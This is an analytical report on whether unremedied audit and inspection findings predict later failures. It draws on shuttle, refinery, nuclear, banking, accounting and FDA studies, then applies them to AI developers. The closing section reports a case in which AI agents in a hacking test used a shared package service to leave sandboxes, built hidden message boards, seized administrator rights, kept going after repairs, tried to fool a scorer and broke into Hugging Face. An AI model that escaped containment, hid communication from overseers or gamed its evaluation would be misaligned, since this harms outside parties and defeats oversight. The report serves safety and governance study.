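In 1983, NASA fixed a symptom. Workers repaired the damaged tiles, but the documents that closed the anomaly did not mention correcting the loss of foam. In 1990, engineers tried to treat the foam itself, but experiments for the investigation board later suggested that trapped gas might not fully explain the foam loss. NASA had closed both anomalies, so a count of open anomalies would have missed the fault that destroyed Columbia.

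Schedule pressure was strongest at NASA, where managers wanted to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by a fixed date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the deadline artificial. At Texas City the pressure was mainly financial. BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries soon after it acquired the site, and more budget cuts followed in 2005.

Faults also went unfixed because organisations waited for better evidence. Federal Reserve staff told the review that they felt pressure to gather more proof before issuing findings or taking enforcement action. NASA's managers asked for an explanation of the October 2002 foam loss and launched two more shuttles before they had one. Both had reasons to want more information, but neither reduced the risk while it waited.

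The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger and described another process, which she called *normalization of deviance*. People break a rule or exceed a limit, and nothing bad happens. They come to treat the departure as normal, and the next one no longer alarms them. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in the boosters, but the shuttles landed safely. NASA's language about foam changed in much the same way. Engineers at first considered it a serious threat, but managers came to call it "in-family", meaning a familiar problem they believed they understood.

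Steven Wallace, a member of the Columbia board, told reporters that NASA had "built a history" without any catastrophic result (The Washington Times, 2003). That history was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each loss of bipod foam had a one-in-three chance of destroying the shuttle, NASA would still have come through the four losses it knew about nearly 20% of the time, because (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. (This treats the losses as equally dangerous, although the size of the foam and the place it struck varied.) Managers therefore needed more than four safe landings to conclude that foam was harmless, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the organisation had tolerated the problem without sufficient engineering justification.

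Once an AI developer replaced a model with a more capable one, a record of harmless violations would go out of date, as test results do.

### Selecting cases by their outcome

All four inquiries began because a serious accident had happened. Researchers call this *selection on the outcome*. Investigators can ask how often accidents had earlier warnings, but a board that has just received a warning needs to know how often such warnings lead to accidents, and the two proportions can be very different.

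In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 refineries explode in a given year, a base rate of 1%. Investigators visit all 10 and find that each had an overdue audit action on its relief system. How well an overdue action predicts an explosion depends on how many of the other 990 refineries also had one, and nobody investigated those.

| If the overdue action is | Refineries that exploded and had it | Other refineries that had it | Share of refineries with it that exploded |
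|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 of 10 | 891 of 990 | 10 of 901, or 1.1% |
| Rare | 10 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 10 of 109, or 9.2% |

The investigators' reports would be identical in both rows. An overdue action barely helps predict which refinery will explode if most refineries have one, but it raises the estimated risk about ninefold if few do. A researcher could find out which is true by checking a random sample of perhaps 50 of the 990 sites without explosions, which would show whether the share with an overdue action was closer to 90% or 10%.

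The Kemeny Commission extended its criticism to the whole nuclear industry only "to the extent that the institutions we investigated are typical". It also noted that, according to a 1974 risk study, the industry had already run its reactors for long enough that an accident like the one at Three Mile Island should have been expected. If so, the accident may have happened there partly by chance, and other plants with equally poor training may have avoided one.

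Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, argues that severe accidents are rare without precursors, which he defines as situations with some of the ingredients of a worse one. That may be true, but almost any workplace has a few such situations. His rule of thumb, based on anecdotal experience, is that events become about 10 times as common with each step down in severity, from accidents to near misses to "compromises" to minor infractions. Taken literally, this means about 1,000 infractions for every accident. Even if infractions came before every accident, an auditor who predicted an accident from each infraction would nearly always be wrong.

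Experiments on hindsight confirm that knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. Before Three Mile Island, operators at Davis-Besse had already misread a stuck valve in much the same way, and at least three people had described the danger in writing. Yet Corcoran writes that few, if any, nuclear engineers would have believed before the accident that operators could misread a valve so badly. The written warnings are much stronger evidence than a colleague's memory, after the accident, of having been worried all along, because the people who wrote them didn't know what would happen.

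Investigators can also mistake a difference in how often they could look for a difference in risk. Five of the seven known losses of foam from the bipod ramp, including the fatal one, happened on Columbia, and the investigation board at first considered faulting NASA for missing the pattern. It then noticed that cameras had captured the ramp on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but on only 14 of Discovery's 30. If every shuttle lost this foam equally often per flight, the chance of Columbia having at least five of the seven losses would be about 1% counting all flights, and about 5% counting only flights where the ramp was photographed. Uneven camera coverage explains part of the pattern, and with only seven events, chance could explain the rest.

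### What the peer banks add

Silicon Valley Bank is the only one of the four cases with a published comparison group. The Federal Reserve (2023) said the bank's 31 open findings were triple the average at peer banks, which puts that average at about 10.

The peer average makes it unlikely that 31 findings was normal for a large bank. If the peers had averaged 30, the total would not have helped explain why Silicon Valley Bank failed and they did not. Its number of unresolved problems was unusual, and supervisors could have seen this before the bank failed.

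This is still weak evidence for a forecast. Only one bank in the comparison is known to have been chosen because it failed, and the Federal Reserve's figure for the others is an average, which doesn't show whether any of them had a similar number of open findings. If five peers also had about 30 and survived, a rule that flagged banks at that level would have raised five false alarms and one correct one. If no peer came close to 30, the rule would look much better.

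The bank might also have had more findings because examiners searched more. Supervisors opened 28 of the 31 findings after the bank moved into a stricter supervisory programme in February 2021, when examiners' hours rose sharply. But the bank still received fewer supervisory resources than its peers through 2021, so extra scrutiny probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The findings suggest a common cause. Weak password management could not have caused depositors to withdraw their money, but a bank that grew faster than its controls might have had trouble with both passwords and liquidity. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a separate inquiry by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, supports this reading. It found that management had emphasised growth and failed to put in place the controls that growth required. The total number of findings may therefore have been a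 sign of poor management, while the liquidity findings described part of how the bank failed. Closing the 13 technology findings would have reduced the total to 18 without making a bank run less likely.

An AI developer's board faces the same difficulty when it learns that the company has, say, 40 open findings. It needs to know how many open findings comparable developers have, how hard each developer searched for problems, and how many of the 40 concern the barriers against a particular disaster.

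### What an inquiry can do that statistics cannot

Accident investigators can reconstruct the sequence of events and ask what would have happened if one step had been different. They can therefore come much closer to showing that a particular finding caused a particular failure, which a correlation across hundreds of banks or refineries could not do.

Three Mile Island is the strongest example. The commission traced the accident from the stuck valve through the misleading light and the reduced flow to the uncovered core, which let it single out the operators' decision to cut back the emergency pumps. Warnings from 1977 and 1978 had concerned exactly that decision. Clear instructions might not have changed what the operators did, but the link between the unremedied finding and the damage is unusually easy to follow. Davis-Besse provides a rough comparison, since a similar valve stuck at a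 similar reactor and the operators made a similar mistake, but at low power and for a much shorter time.

Inquiries can also correct the records that a statistical study would rely on. NASA's files contained no anomaly reports for two of the foam losses, and the Columbia board discovered those losses only because it made the agency review its old images.

Investigators can trace physical events with more certainty than the reasons behind people's decisions. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank and the inspector general's report both criticised the bank's managers and supervisors. But the law firm Davis Polk points out that the two reports disagreed about why supervision had been weak. The Federal Reserve's review partly blamed a less assertive supervisory culture that had developed under a former official, and the inspector general's report did not.

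Investigators at an AI developer could test some causal claims more directly than the Columbia investigators, who could not repeat the shuttle's launch with better foam. If the company had kept the model, its tools and the logs, they could recreate the conditions before an incident, fix one finding, and run the system many times to see whether the incident became less common. The test would work best for technical findings, such as a missing permission check. It would provide little evidence about whether managers would have delayed a release if they had seen the right report.

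## Statistical studies of inspection findings and later failures

Accident inquiries rarely examine the organisations that had the same warning signs and came to no harm. To include them, researchers need records on hundreds or thousands of organisations, and some of the best come from company accounting. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 404 requires listed companies to report each year on whether the controls over their accounts work, and the larger ones must also get an outside auditor's opinion.

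A *material weakness* is a flaw in a company's financial reporting controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could get through. If the company doesn't fix it, the weakness should appear again in the next year's report, so outsiders can see which findings stayed open. The later failures are fraud, lawsuits and restatements (corrections to published accounts). These are very different from an AI agent escaping, but the data also include the companies where nothing went wrong.

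### Companies that left weaknesses unfixed

*The failure to remediate previously disclosed material weaknesses in internal controls* (Hammersley, Myers and Zhou, 2012) compared companies that disclosed the same weakness two years running with companies that disclosed one and then fixed it. The companies that hadn't fixed theirs were more likely to miss filing deadlines and to have an auditor doubt that they would survive, and they paid higher interest rates. The more weaknesses they had, the more their audit fees rose and the more likely their auditor was to resign.

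Some of these outcomes are reactions to the finding itself. A lender who reads about an unfixed weakness may charge more even if the accounts contain no errors. The two groups also differed from the start. Companies were less likely to fix a weakness if it affected the whole company, if they operated abroad or in several lines of business, or if they had a small audit committee. A company's complexity may make it both file late and fix its controls slowly, so the late filings don't show that the unfixed weakness caused the delay.

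Hee, in *Material weakness remediation and accounting-related litigation*, studied a more direct harm, lawsuits over companies' accounting, using data from 2004 to 2012. Hee counted a weakness as fixed if the company's auditor gave its controls a clean opinion within two years. The analysis controlled for size, profitability, debt, sales growth, the number of weaknesses and several other factors. Companies that fixed their weaknesses had about 45% lower odds of a lawsuit (the coefficient was −0.60, and e^−0.60 ≈ 0.55). The result was significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence. The link was stronger for weaknesses in core accounts, such as sales and operating costs, than for those in areas such as tax.

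The order of events is unclear because Hee counted lawsuits from the year after the weakness, while a fix could come two years after it. Some lawsuits may have come before the fix, and a company busy defending itself in court might take longer to repair its controls.

Repeat findings are common in accounting. *Repeat offenders*, an academic study of companies with several years of weaknesses, found that such companies accounted for about 40% of auditors' adverse opinions on controls in an average year. In reports by companies' own managers, which cover many smaller firms, the share of adverse reports that were repeats reached 76% in 2025, according to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*. When repeats are that common, knowing that a company is a repeat case does little to narrow down which companies will fail later. Even if every later failure came from the repeat group, that group's failure rate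 would be only about 1.3 times (1 ÷ 0.76) the average for all companies with adverse reports.

### Weak controls and later fraud

*Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) is the strongest study of what happens after auditors report a weakness. It covers 14,093 audit opinions on companies' internal controls, for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. Of these opinions, 1,488 reported at least one material weakness. The study used settled shareholder lawsuits and federal enforcement cases to identify 127 accounting frauds that came to light within three years of an opinion.

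The study excluded frauds that surfaced within a week of the auditor's opinion, because an auditor who already knows about a fraud will report weak controls. The average gap between the opinion and the fraud surfacing was 526 days, so in most cases the finding clearly came first.

Companies with weaknesses tend to differ from other companies in ways that might also make fraud more likely. The researchers therefore tried to pair each case with a company that had never reported a weakness but looked equally likely to have one, based on its size, losses, sales growth, mergers, risk of bankruptcy and other features. They found close matches for 1,406 of the cases.

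| | Company-years | Fraud came to light within three years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material weakness | 1,406 | 35 | 2.49% |
| No material weakness | 1,406 | 13 | 0.92% |

Companies whose auditors had reported a weakness were about 2.7 times as likely as other companies to have a fraud come to light. The positive predictive value was only 2.5%, so about 39 of every 40 warnings were not followed by a known fraud. Some of those 39 companies may have had frauds that were never exposed. Sensitivity was also low, at 28%, because auditors had reported a weakness before only 36 of the 127 frauds.

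A bad audit can also prompt lawyers and regulators to investigate a company more closely, so they may expose more frauds at companies that disclose weaknesses even if those companies commit no more than others. Donelson and colleagues read the legal complaints for the 36 frauds and found that only three mentioned the weakness. The link between weaknesses and fraud held when they excluded those three, and also when they allowed for extra work by auditors in the following year. They then used a score that measures how suspicious a company's accounts look, whether or not a fraud has been exposed. It averaged 1.41 at companies with weaknesses and 0.60 at the matched companies. Closer scrutiny therefore probably doesn't explain the whole link, but anyone studying AI developers would have to deal with the same problem, because a developer that starts logging everything after a bad audit will record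 more incidents.

The researchers also examined why weaknesses and fraud went together. If a weak control over one account lets managers falsify that account, the fraud should be in the same place as the weakness. That was true of only five of the 27 frauds already under way when the auditor reported. Company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accounting staff or poor control over subsidiaries, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one account or process didn't.

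Weaknesses did not predict frauds that began later or shareholder lawsuits about matters other than the accounts, as they should have if careless or dishonest managers had caused both the weaknesses and the fraud. Donelson and colleagues concluded that company-wide weaknesses give top managers a general opportunity to commit fraud anywhere in the accounts.

Two limitations weaken the case against a common cause. Only nine of the 36 frauds began after the weakness report, so few that the study could easily have missed a real link. The study also counted unethical staff and doubts about senior managers' competence or honesty as company-wide weaknesses, which makes it hard to separate the opportunity for fraud that a weakness creates from the character of the people running the company.

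Lobo, Wang and colleagues (2017) found a similar split in share prices. In their study, companies with material weaknesses were more likely to suffer a later crash, and company-wide weaknesses accounted for most of the link. The link appeared for weaknesses disclosed under Section 302 of the act, but not consistently for those disclosed under Section 404.

Studies also differ on whether the number of weaknesses matters. Companies with more weaknesses had a higher risk of a crash in the study by Lobo and colleagues and a higher risk of a lawsuit in Hee's. In the fraud study, knowing how many weaknesses a company had added nothing to knowing that it had at least one.

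### Repeat findings and fixes that failed

Donelson and colleagues found that a weakness that appeared two years in a row predicted fraud no better than one that appeared once. Their study is one of the few direct tests of whether repeat findings predict serious harm.

However, the test had little chance of detecting a difference. A fraud exposed before the second report could never count as following a repeat finding, even if the company had done nothing about the weakness. Of the 35 company-years in the matched sample with both a weakness and a later fraud, 14 had no further opinion before the fraud came out, 18 had a clean opinion, and only three had a repeat weakness. The 18 with a clean opinion took longer to be exposed as frauds than the others. This could mean that fixing controls doesn't help, but it could also be because a fraud that stays hidden for longer leaves more time for an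 auditor to issue a clean opinion.

Donelson and colleagues suspected that some of those companies had done just enough to satisfy their auditors without fixing the underlying weakness. Imdieke (2016), in *Failed Remediation of Material Weaknesses*, found evidence that this happens. He studied 1,606 cases in which a company disclosed a weakness between 2004 and 2013 and later received a clean opinion. He counted the fix as a failure if the company had to restate its accounts for the year of the clean opinion or for any of the next three years. Up to 18.5% of the fixes failed, though the true rate may be lower because the later error may have had nothing to do with the original weakness.

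Companies in financial distress, or under pressure to restore their credibility, were more likely to have a fix fail. Those that combined several kinds of repair, such as investing in staff and improving their review procedures, were less likely to have one fail. In a matched sample of 528 cases, companies that waited until the next annual report to announce a fix were 10.3% less likely to see it fail than those that announced it earlier. In a later version of the study covering filings from 2004 to 2018, fixes declared within a year were again more likely to fail, according to the Mendoza College of Business, where one of the researchers teaches.

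Auditors sometimes accepted a fix too easily. Imdieke cites a 2011 inspection which found that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had treated some weaknesses as fixed because of planned work, and had not checked whether the work was done. A red team that marks a jailbreak as fixed because engineers have scheduled a patch would be making the same mistake.

Imdieke does not compare the 18.5% with the rate at companies that never had a weakness, some of which also restate their accounts. Myllymäki made that comparison in *The Persistence in the Association between Section 404 Material Weaknesses* and found that companies were still more likely to misstate their accounts for two years after their last reported weakness, though the difference shrank with time. Myllymäki attributes this to control problems that were more widespread than the companies had acknowledged.

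Failed fixes also hide part of the danger of leaving a finding open. Suppose, hypothetically, that a finding has a 5% chance of causing an incident if nobody fixes it and a 1% chance after a real fix. If 18.5% of the findings marked "closed" are still there, the closed group's risk is:

(0.185 × 5%) + (0.815 × 1%) ≈ 1.7%

Open findings then appear about three times as dangerous as closed ones, although they are five times as dangerous as fixed ones.

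### Failures with no warning on file

*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examined companies that had restated their accounts and whose controls had been weak when they made the original errors. Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a weakness at the time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective. According to Imdieke, the share that reported a weakness fell from 35% in 2004 to less than 15% in 2009.

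Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later counted 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them, or 20%, had disclosed a weakness before announcing the restatement, Global Compliance News reported. Of the other 525, 314 acknowledged one afterwards. Including the 28% for fraud, the sensitivity of material-weakness reports in these studies was roughly 20% to 32%, so an investor who watched only the companies with reported weaknesses would have missed at least two-thirds of the failures.

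In *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka used confidential data from the US audit regulator. They found that an important and neglected reason for missed weaknesses was that auditors had not identified the relevant controls to test. An AI developer could have the same gap if it tested its chatbot thoroughly but never examined what its coding agents could reach on the internal network.

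Incentives also affected the reports. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to disclose an existing weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditor large fees for other services. Companies were more likely to disclose one if they had recently changed managers or auditors, or if the auditor had put in more work.

Among companies that restated their accounts, those that had reported weaknesses beforehand were more likely to face penalties than those that had not, according to the American Accounting Association. This may be because a written warning gives regulators evidence that managers knew about the problem. If AI developers expected similar treatment, they would have a reason to write down less.

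### Inspectors who return to the same factory

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medical devices, normally every two years, and rates what it finds. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested whether these ratings predicted product recalls. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006, according to Today's Medical Developments. The study used a Cox model, which estimates how a factor such as a poor rating changes the rate of recalls.

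Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma that the ratings from an inspector's first visit to a site were "highly predictive" of recalls and that those from repeat visits were much less so (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017). A plant's risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits by the same inspector, whatever rating the inspector gave. By the third audit it was 57% higher, according to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*.

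Ball thought the likely reason was complacency. If so, sending different inspectors should help. The researchers estimated that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total (INFORMS, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017). That estimate comes from a statistical model rather than a trial. If the FDA tended to send the same inspector back to difficult plants, the plants themselves would explain part of the pattern, and rotation would prevent fewer recalls.

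Earlier researchers had also noticed complacency, but they measured it by counting violations. Ball objected that violations could drop either because the plant had improved or because the inspector had stopped noticing them. He preferred recalls because they are harder to manipulate. Recalls are also imperfect, since a company has to notice a defect before it can recall the product, and a careless maker may notice fewer defects.

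An AI developer's red team is in a similar position when it tests the fifth version of a model. Knowing how earlier versions failed makes the team faster, but it may keep checking for those failures and miss a new kind. The developer could check for this cheaply by giving the same version to people who have never seen the model and comparing what each group finds.

### Weaknesses that outsiders can measure

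Researchers can avoid some of these problems in computer security, because outsiders can measure part of an organisation's security themselves. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues set out to forecast security incidents, including data breaches, without the organisations' help, using 258 measurements of each organisation's network.

One group of measurements covered signs of mismanagement. Liu's slides for *Quantitative Cybersecurity* list examples such as badly configured security certificates and mail servers. Another group, taken from 11 public blacklists, covered spam, phishing and scanning from the organisation's own addresses. The researchers used three public databases to identify organisations that had suffered incidents.

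This design avoids the main fault of the accounting data, because researchers examine every network in the same way and no company can improve its record by withholding information. The incident databases are less consistent, because they can only include attacks that somebody noticed and made public.

The two groups of measurements also indicate different things. A badly configured server is a weakness that an attacker might use later, whereas spam from a company's own network may mean that an attacker has already taken over some of its computers. A forecast that relies on the spam may therefore be detecting the early stages of an incident. Similarly, in accounting, 27 of the 36 frauds that came to light after a weakness report had begun before it. A warning of this kind is still useful to a board, but the right response is to investigate immediately rather than schedule a repair.

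Outsiders could apply part of this approach to AI developers by running a standard set of jailbreaks against each public model every month. But these outsiders can't see what an internal agent has permission to do, or whether anybody reads the alerts it triggers, so they would miss the weaknesses most relevant to an escape.

### Why more findings can mean a safer organisation

The number of findings depends on how many faults exist and on how well people look for them. Here are two invented AI developers.

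| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that exist | 100 | 60 |
| Faults found | 80 | 20 |
| Faults found and fixed | 70 | 10 |
| Faults found but still open | 10 | 10 |
| All faults that remain | 30 | 50 |

Developer B has 50 faults left and Developer A has 30, but A has recorded four times as many findings, so a board that compared only total findings would think A far more dangerous. Comparing open findings wouldn't show the difference either, because each developer has 10 and B's other 40 faults are unrecorded.

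The accounting studies show some signs of this effect. Auditors who worked harder were more likely to report a weakness that existed, and companies with equally weak controls could look better because nobody had reported the problem. Silicon Valley Bank's total also grew after supervisors began to examine it more closely. Voluntary reports are even more ambiguous. If staff start to trust that managers won't punish them for admitting a mistake, they should report more near misses even though the work is no more dangerous. If managers then act on the reports, the work becomes safer while the number of reports stays high. A company that disciplines people for what they report can expect fewer reports and more faults.

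Counts of findings are more informative when inspectors search every company equally hard and use the same threshold for reporting a problem. Counts of material weaknesses in financial controls come closer to meeting these conditions than counts of red-team findings do, because the law defines a material weakness and outside auditors check the larger companies. That may be why studies found more lawsuits and share-price crashes at companies with more material weaknesses.

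A developer can also estimate how much its searches miss by having two teams look separately. Suppose the first finds 40 faults, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the faults, there are about 100:

(40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 faults, so about 42 remain unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will find the easy faults. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimated total is too low. If the teams have the same training and tools, the error could be large.

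### Which results might apply to AI developers

The studies measured different things, so the figures in the last column don't form a ranking.

| Study | Finding | Later outcome | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammersley and colleagues | Same weakness reported two years running | Late filings, doubts about survival, higher interest | Worse than at companies that fixed theirs |
| Hee | Weakness fixed within two years | Accounting lawsuit | About 45% lower odds, on weak evidence |
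| Donelson and colleagues | Any material weakness | Fraud exposed within three years | 2.5%, against 0.9% at similar companies |
| Donelson and colleagues | Weakness limited to one account or process | Fraud already under way | No link found |
| Donelson and colleagues | Weakness repeated the next year | Fraud exposed within three years | No added risk found, but very few cases |
| Imdieke | Weakness declared fixed | Restated accounts | Up to 18.5%, with no comparison group |
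| Myllymäki | Weakness in earlier years | Misstated accounts | Higher risk for two years |
| Ball and colleagues | Poor inspection rating | Product recall | Reliable on an inspector's first visit, much less so later |

These numbers should not be used in an AI developer's risk model. The 2.7-fold difference in fraud, for instance, came from comparing thousands of listed companies under one law, and there is no reason to expect the same difference in break-ins between AI developers with and without unremedied jailbreak findings. There are also too few leading AI developers to measure a new ratio by comparing them. Suppose three of six developers have many unremedied findings, and exactly three of the six have a serious incident over the next few years. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so the two groups would match by chance one time in 20. Even a perfect match would only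 just reach the usual standard for statistical significance, and a match of two out of three would not reach it.

Matching would also be harder for AI developers. Donelson and colleagues could find a similar company for almost every company with a weakness. The leading AI developers differ in size, products, pace of release and how much they let agents do, so none of them has five close matches.

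The results that depend on people's incentives are more likely to apply to AI developers than those that depend on accounting. Companies under pressure declared problems fixed too soon, and some auditors counted promised repairs as completed ones. AI developers face similar pressure before a release, and their staff also want to close tickets. Some of the findings a developer has marked closed are therefore probably still unfixed, but only its own retests can show how large that share is.

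The low sensitivity probably applies to AI developers in some form, since auditors faced legal penalties and public disclosure and still did not warn of most failures. An AI developer's tracker can include minor findings that companies never have to publish, so it could catch a larger share of incidents than the accounting reports did, but with many more false alarms.

The difference between company-wide and narrow weaknesses may be the most useful result for a developer that changes its models every few months. Half of the frauds took more than 464 days to be discovered, and by then a developer might have replaced the model in which its red team found a jailbreak. But if product managers can switch off monitoring without anyone else's approval, that weakness affects every model the company releases until somebody changes the rule.

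## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. In the seven weeks before, several groups of OpenAI staff had each seen part of the problem. The public record shows how each group responded, which the accounting studies could not. But this is a single case, and people examined it so closely only because it ended badly.

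Most of the record comes from two accounts. OpenAI's technical report gives a dated timeline, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and wrote to each other. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

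The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, environments that it meant to cut off from the internet. It switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents still needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI ran a shared service called Artifactory that fetched packages from outside and passed them on. Many sandboxes used the same login for it, so sandboxes that OpenAI meant to keep apart all connected to one service that could store files and reach the internet.

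### What staff saw and what they did

On April 20, an agent wrote its own file to the package service, the first time OpenAI knows of this happening. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found similar notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any employee noticed at the time.

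On May 26, agents used the package service to get onto the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whether it recorded what it saw, or whom it told. Agents kept using the board and reaching outside addresses in June.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. They apparently didn't know about the administrator rights, which responders discovered only on July 5.

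The agents kept using the service heavily for another week, until it stopped working late on July 4. The next day, responders found a user account that no employee had created and other signs that agents had taken control. They opened a security incident and took the service offline. By July 6 they had removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, restricted the requests agents could send, and started a fresh copy of the service. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that this erased all the old messages. The company also reported the flaw to the software's maker.

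According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point and did not see how much the agents' communication mattered. The company's on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had started a new message board.

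OpenAI's account mentions no further alert until July 19. By then, agents had run code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users, and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. The July 19 alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in. On July 20, staff found evidence connecting the two events.

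| Date | What staff knew | Who knew | What they fixed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 to mid-May | Apparently nothing | Nobody, as far as is known | Nothing | Agents could write to a shared service |
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Nothing that OpenAI reports | The board and the route to the internet |
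| June 27 | Agents in a test were scanning the network and using the package service as a board and stepping stone | Responders and on-call staff | Nothing, and the test continued | The board, the route to the internet and the agents' administrator rights |
| July 5–6 | Agents had taken control of the package service | Responders and their leaders | The shared login, the known route to administrator rights and some kinds of request | Unknown flaws in the service, a place to leave messages, the impossible tasks and the persistent model |
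| July 8–13 | Apparently nothing | Nobody, as far as is known | Nothing | Agents had internet access and a new board |

Each of these findings may have looked manageable on its own. The team in May knew that agents could reach the internet. The staff on call in June knew that agents were working together and probing the network. The leaders in July knew that agents could take over the package service. At Davis-Besse, inspectors underrated three faults because they scored them one at a time, and OpenAI's staff may have done something similar. OpenAI hasn't published any severity ratings, so nobody outside the company can check.

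### Why the July repair did not hold

OpenAI fixed a real weakness, so agents that later sought administrator rights had to find another way to get them. But blocking that route could not have been enough to contain the agents, because they had already used the package service to reach the internet in May, a month before any of them became administrators.

After the break-in, OpenAI made much broader changes, which give a rough idea of what the earlier repair had left alone.

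| Condition | Repair of July 5–6 | Response from July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could become administrators of the package service | Blocked the known route | Removed the service from the research environment |
| The service could reach the internet | Restricted some kinds of request | Denied all outside access at first |
| Agents could leave each other messages | Erased the old messages | Disabled 311 repositories used for messages, then removed the service |
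| Many test tasks were probably impossible | No change reported | Disabled the test |
| The main model was unusually persistent | No change reported | Stopped all use of the model |

As long as the package service could contact the outside world on an agent's behalf, any undiscovered flaw in it was a possible way out. OpenAI's timeline lists three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, all on July 6 and all unsuccessful. It doesn't record who made them or whether anyone took the failures as proof that the repair worked. Three failures would have been weak evidence, and the agents could still try other methods. They found another flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about.

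Agents kept writing messages after the old ones were erased. Before the repair they had left notes in files, and afterwards they put messages in folder names. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack while the old board and internet route were open, and the model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising such channels. By July, part of the problem was therefore in the model itself, and rebuilding a server could not remove it.

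The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym tells an agent to break into a program using one particular bug, but in some programs that bug can't give the agent what it needs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

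(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the intended bug. If that is right, some of the tasks that count as solved must have been solved in an unintended way. Agents also have more time to stumble on the board when a task is hard, so the factor of 47 doesn't measure the effect of impossibility alone. Still, a gap this large makes it very likely that impossible tasks caused much of the traffic.

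The agents responded to an impossible task based on a misunderstanding about how they would be scored. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that count as answers. They didn't just submit the codes, because they had read a paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their logs for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the codes alone would have earned full marks. The agents began a long effort to fool the scorer they expected, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. None of the earlier findings concerned the misunderstanding about scoring, although clearing it up might have prevented the attack.

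The main model made matters worse because OpenAI had trained it to be persistent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents when tests resumed. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 agents each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out on their own. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 86% (1 − 0.9999^20,000). That agent could then tell the others. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 joined the attack. A flaw that almost no single agent could find was therefore a serious danger when so many agents were running and could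 share what they found. A test with a handful of agents would probably have missed it.

### The employees' emails

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (September 2026) that at least two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in. The employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company then added no security protocols.

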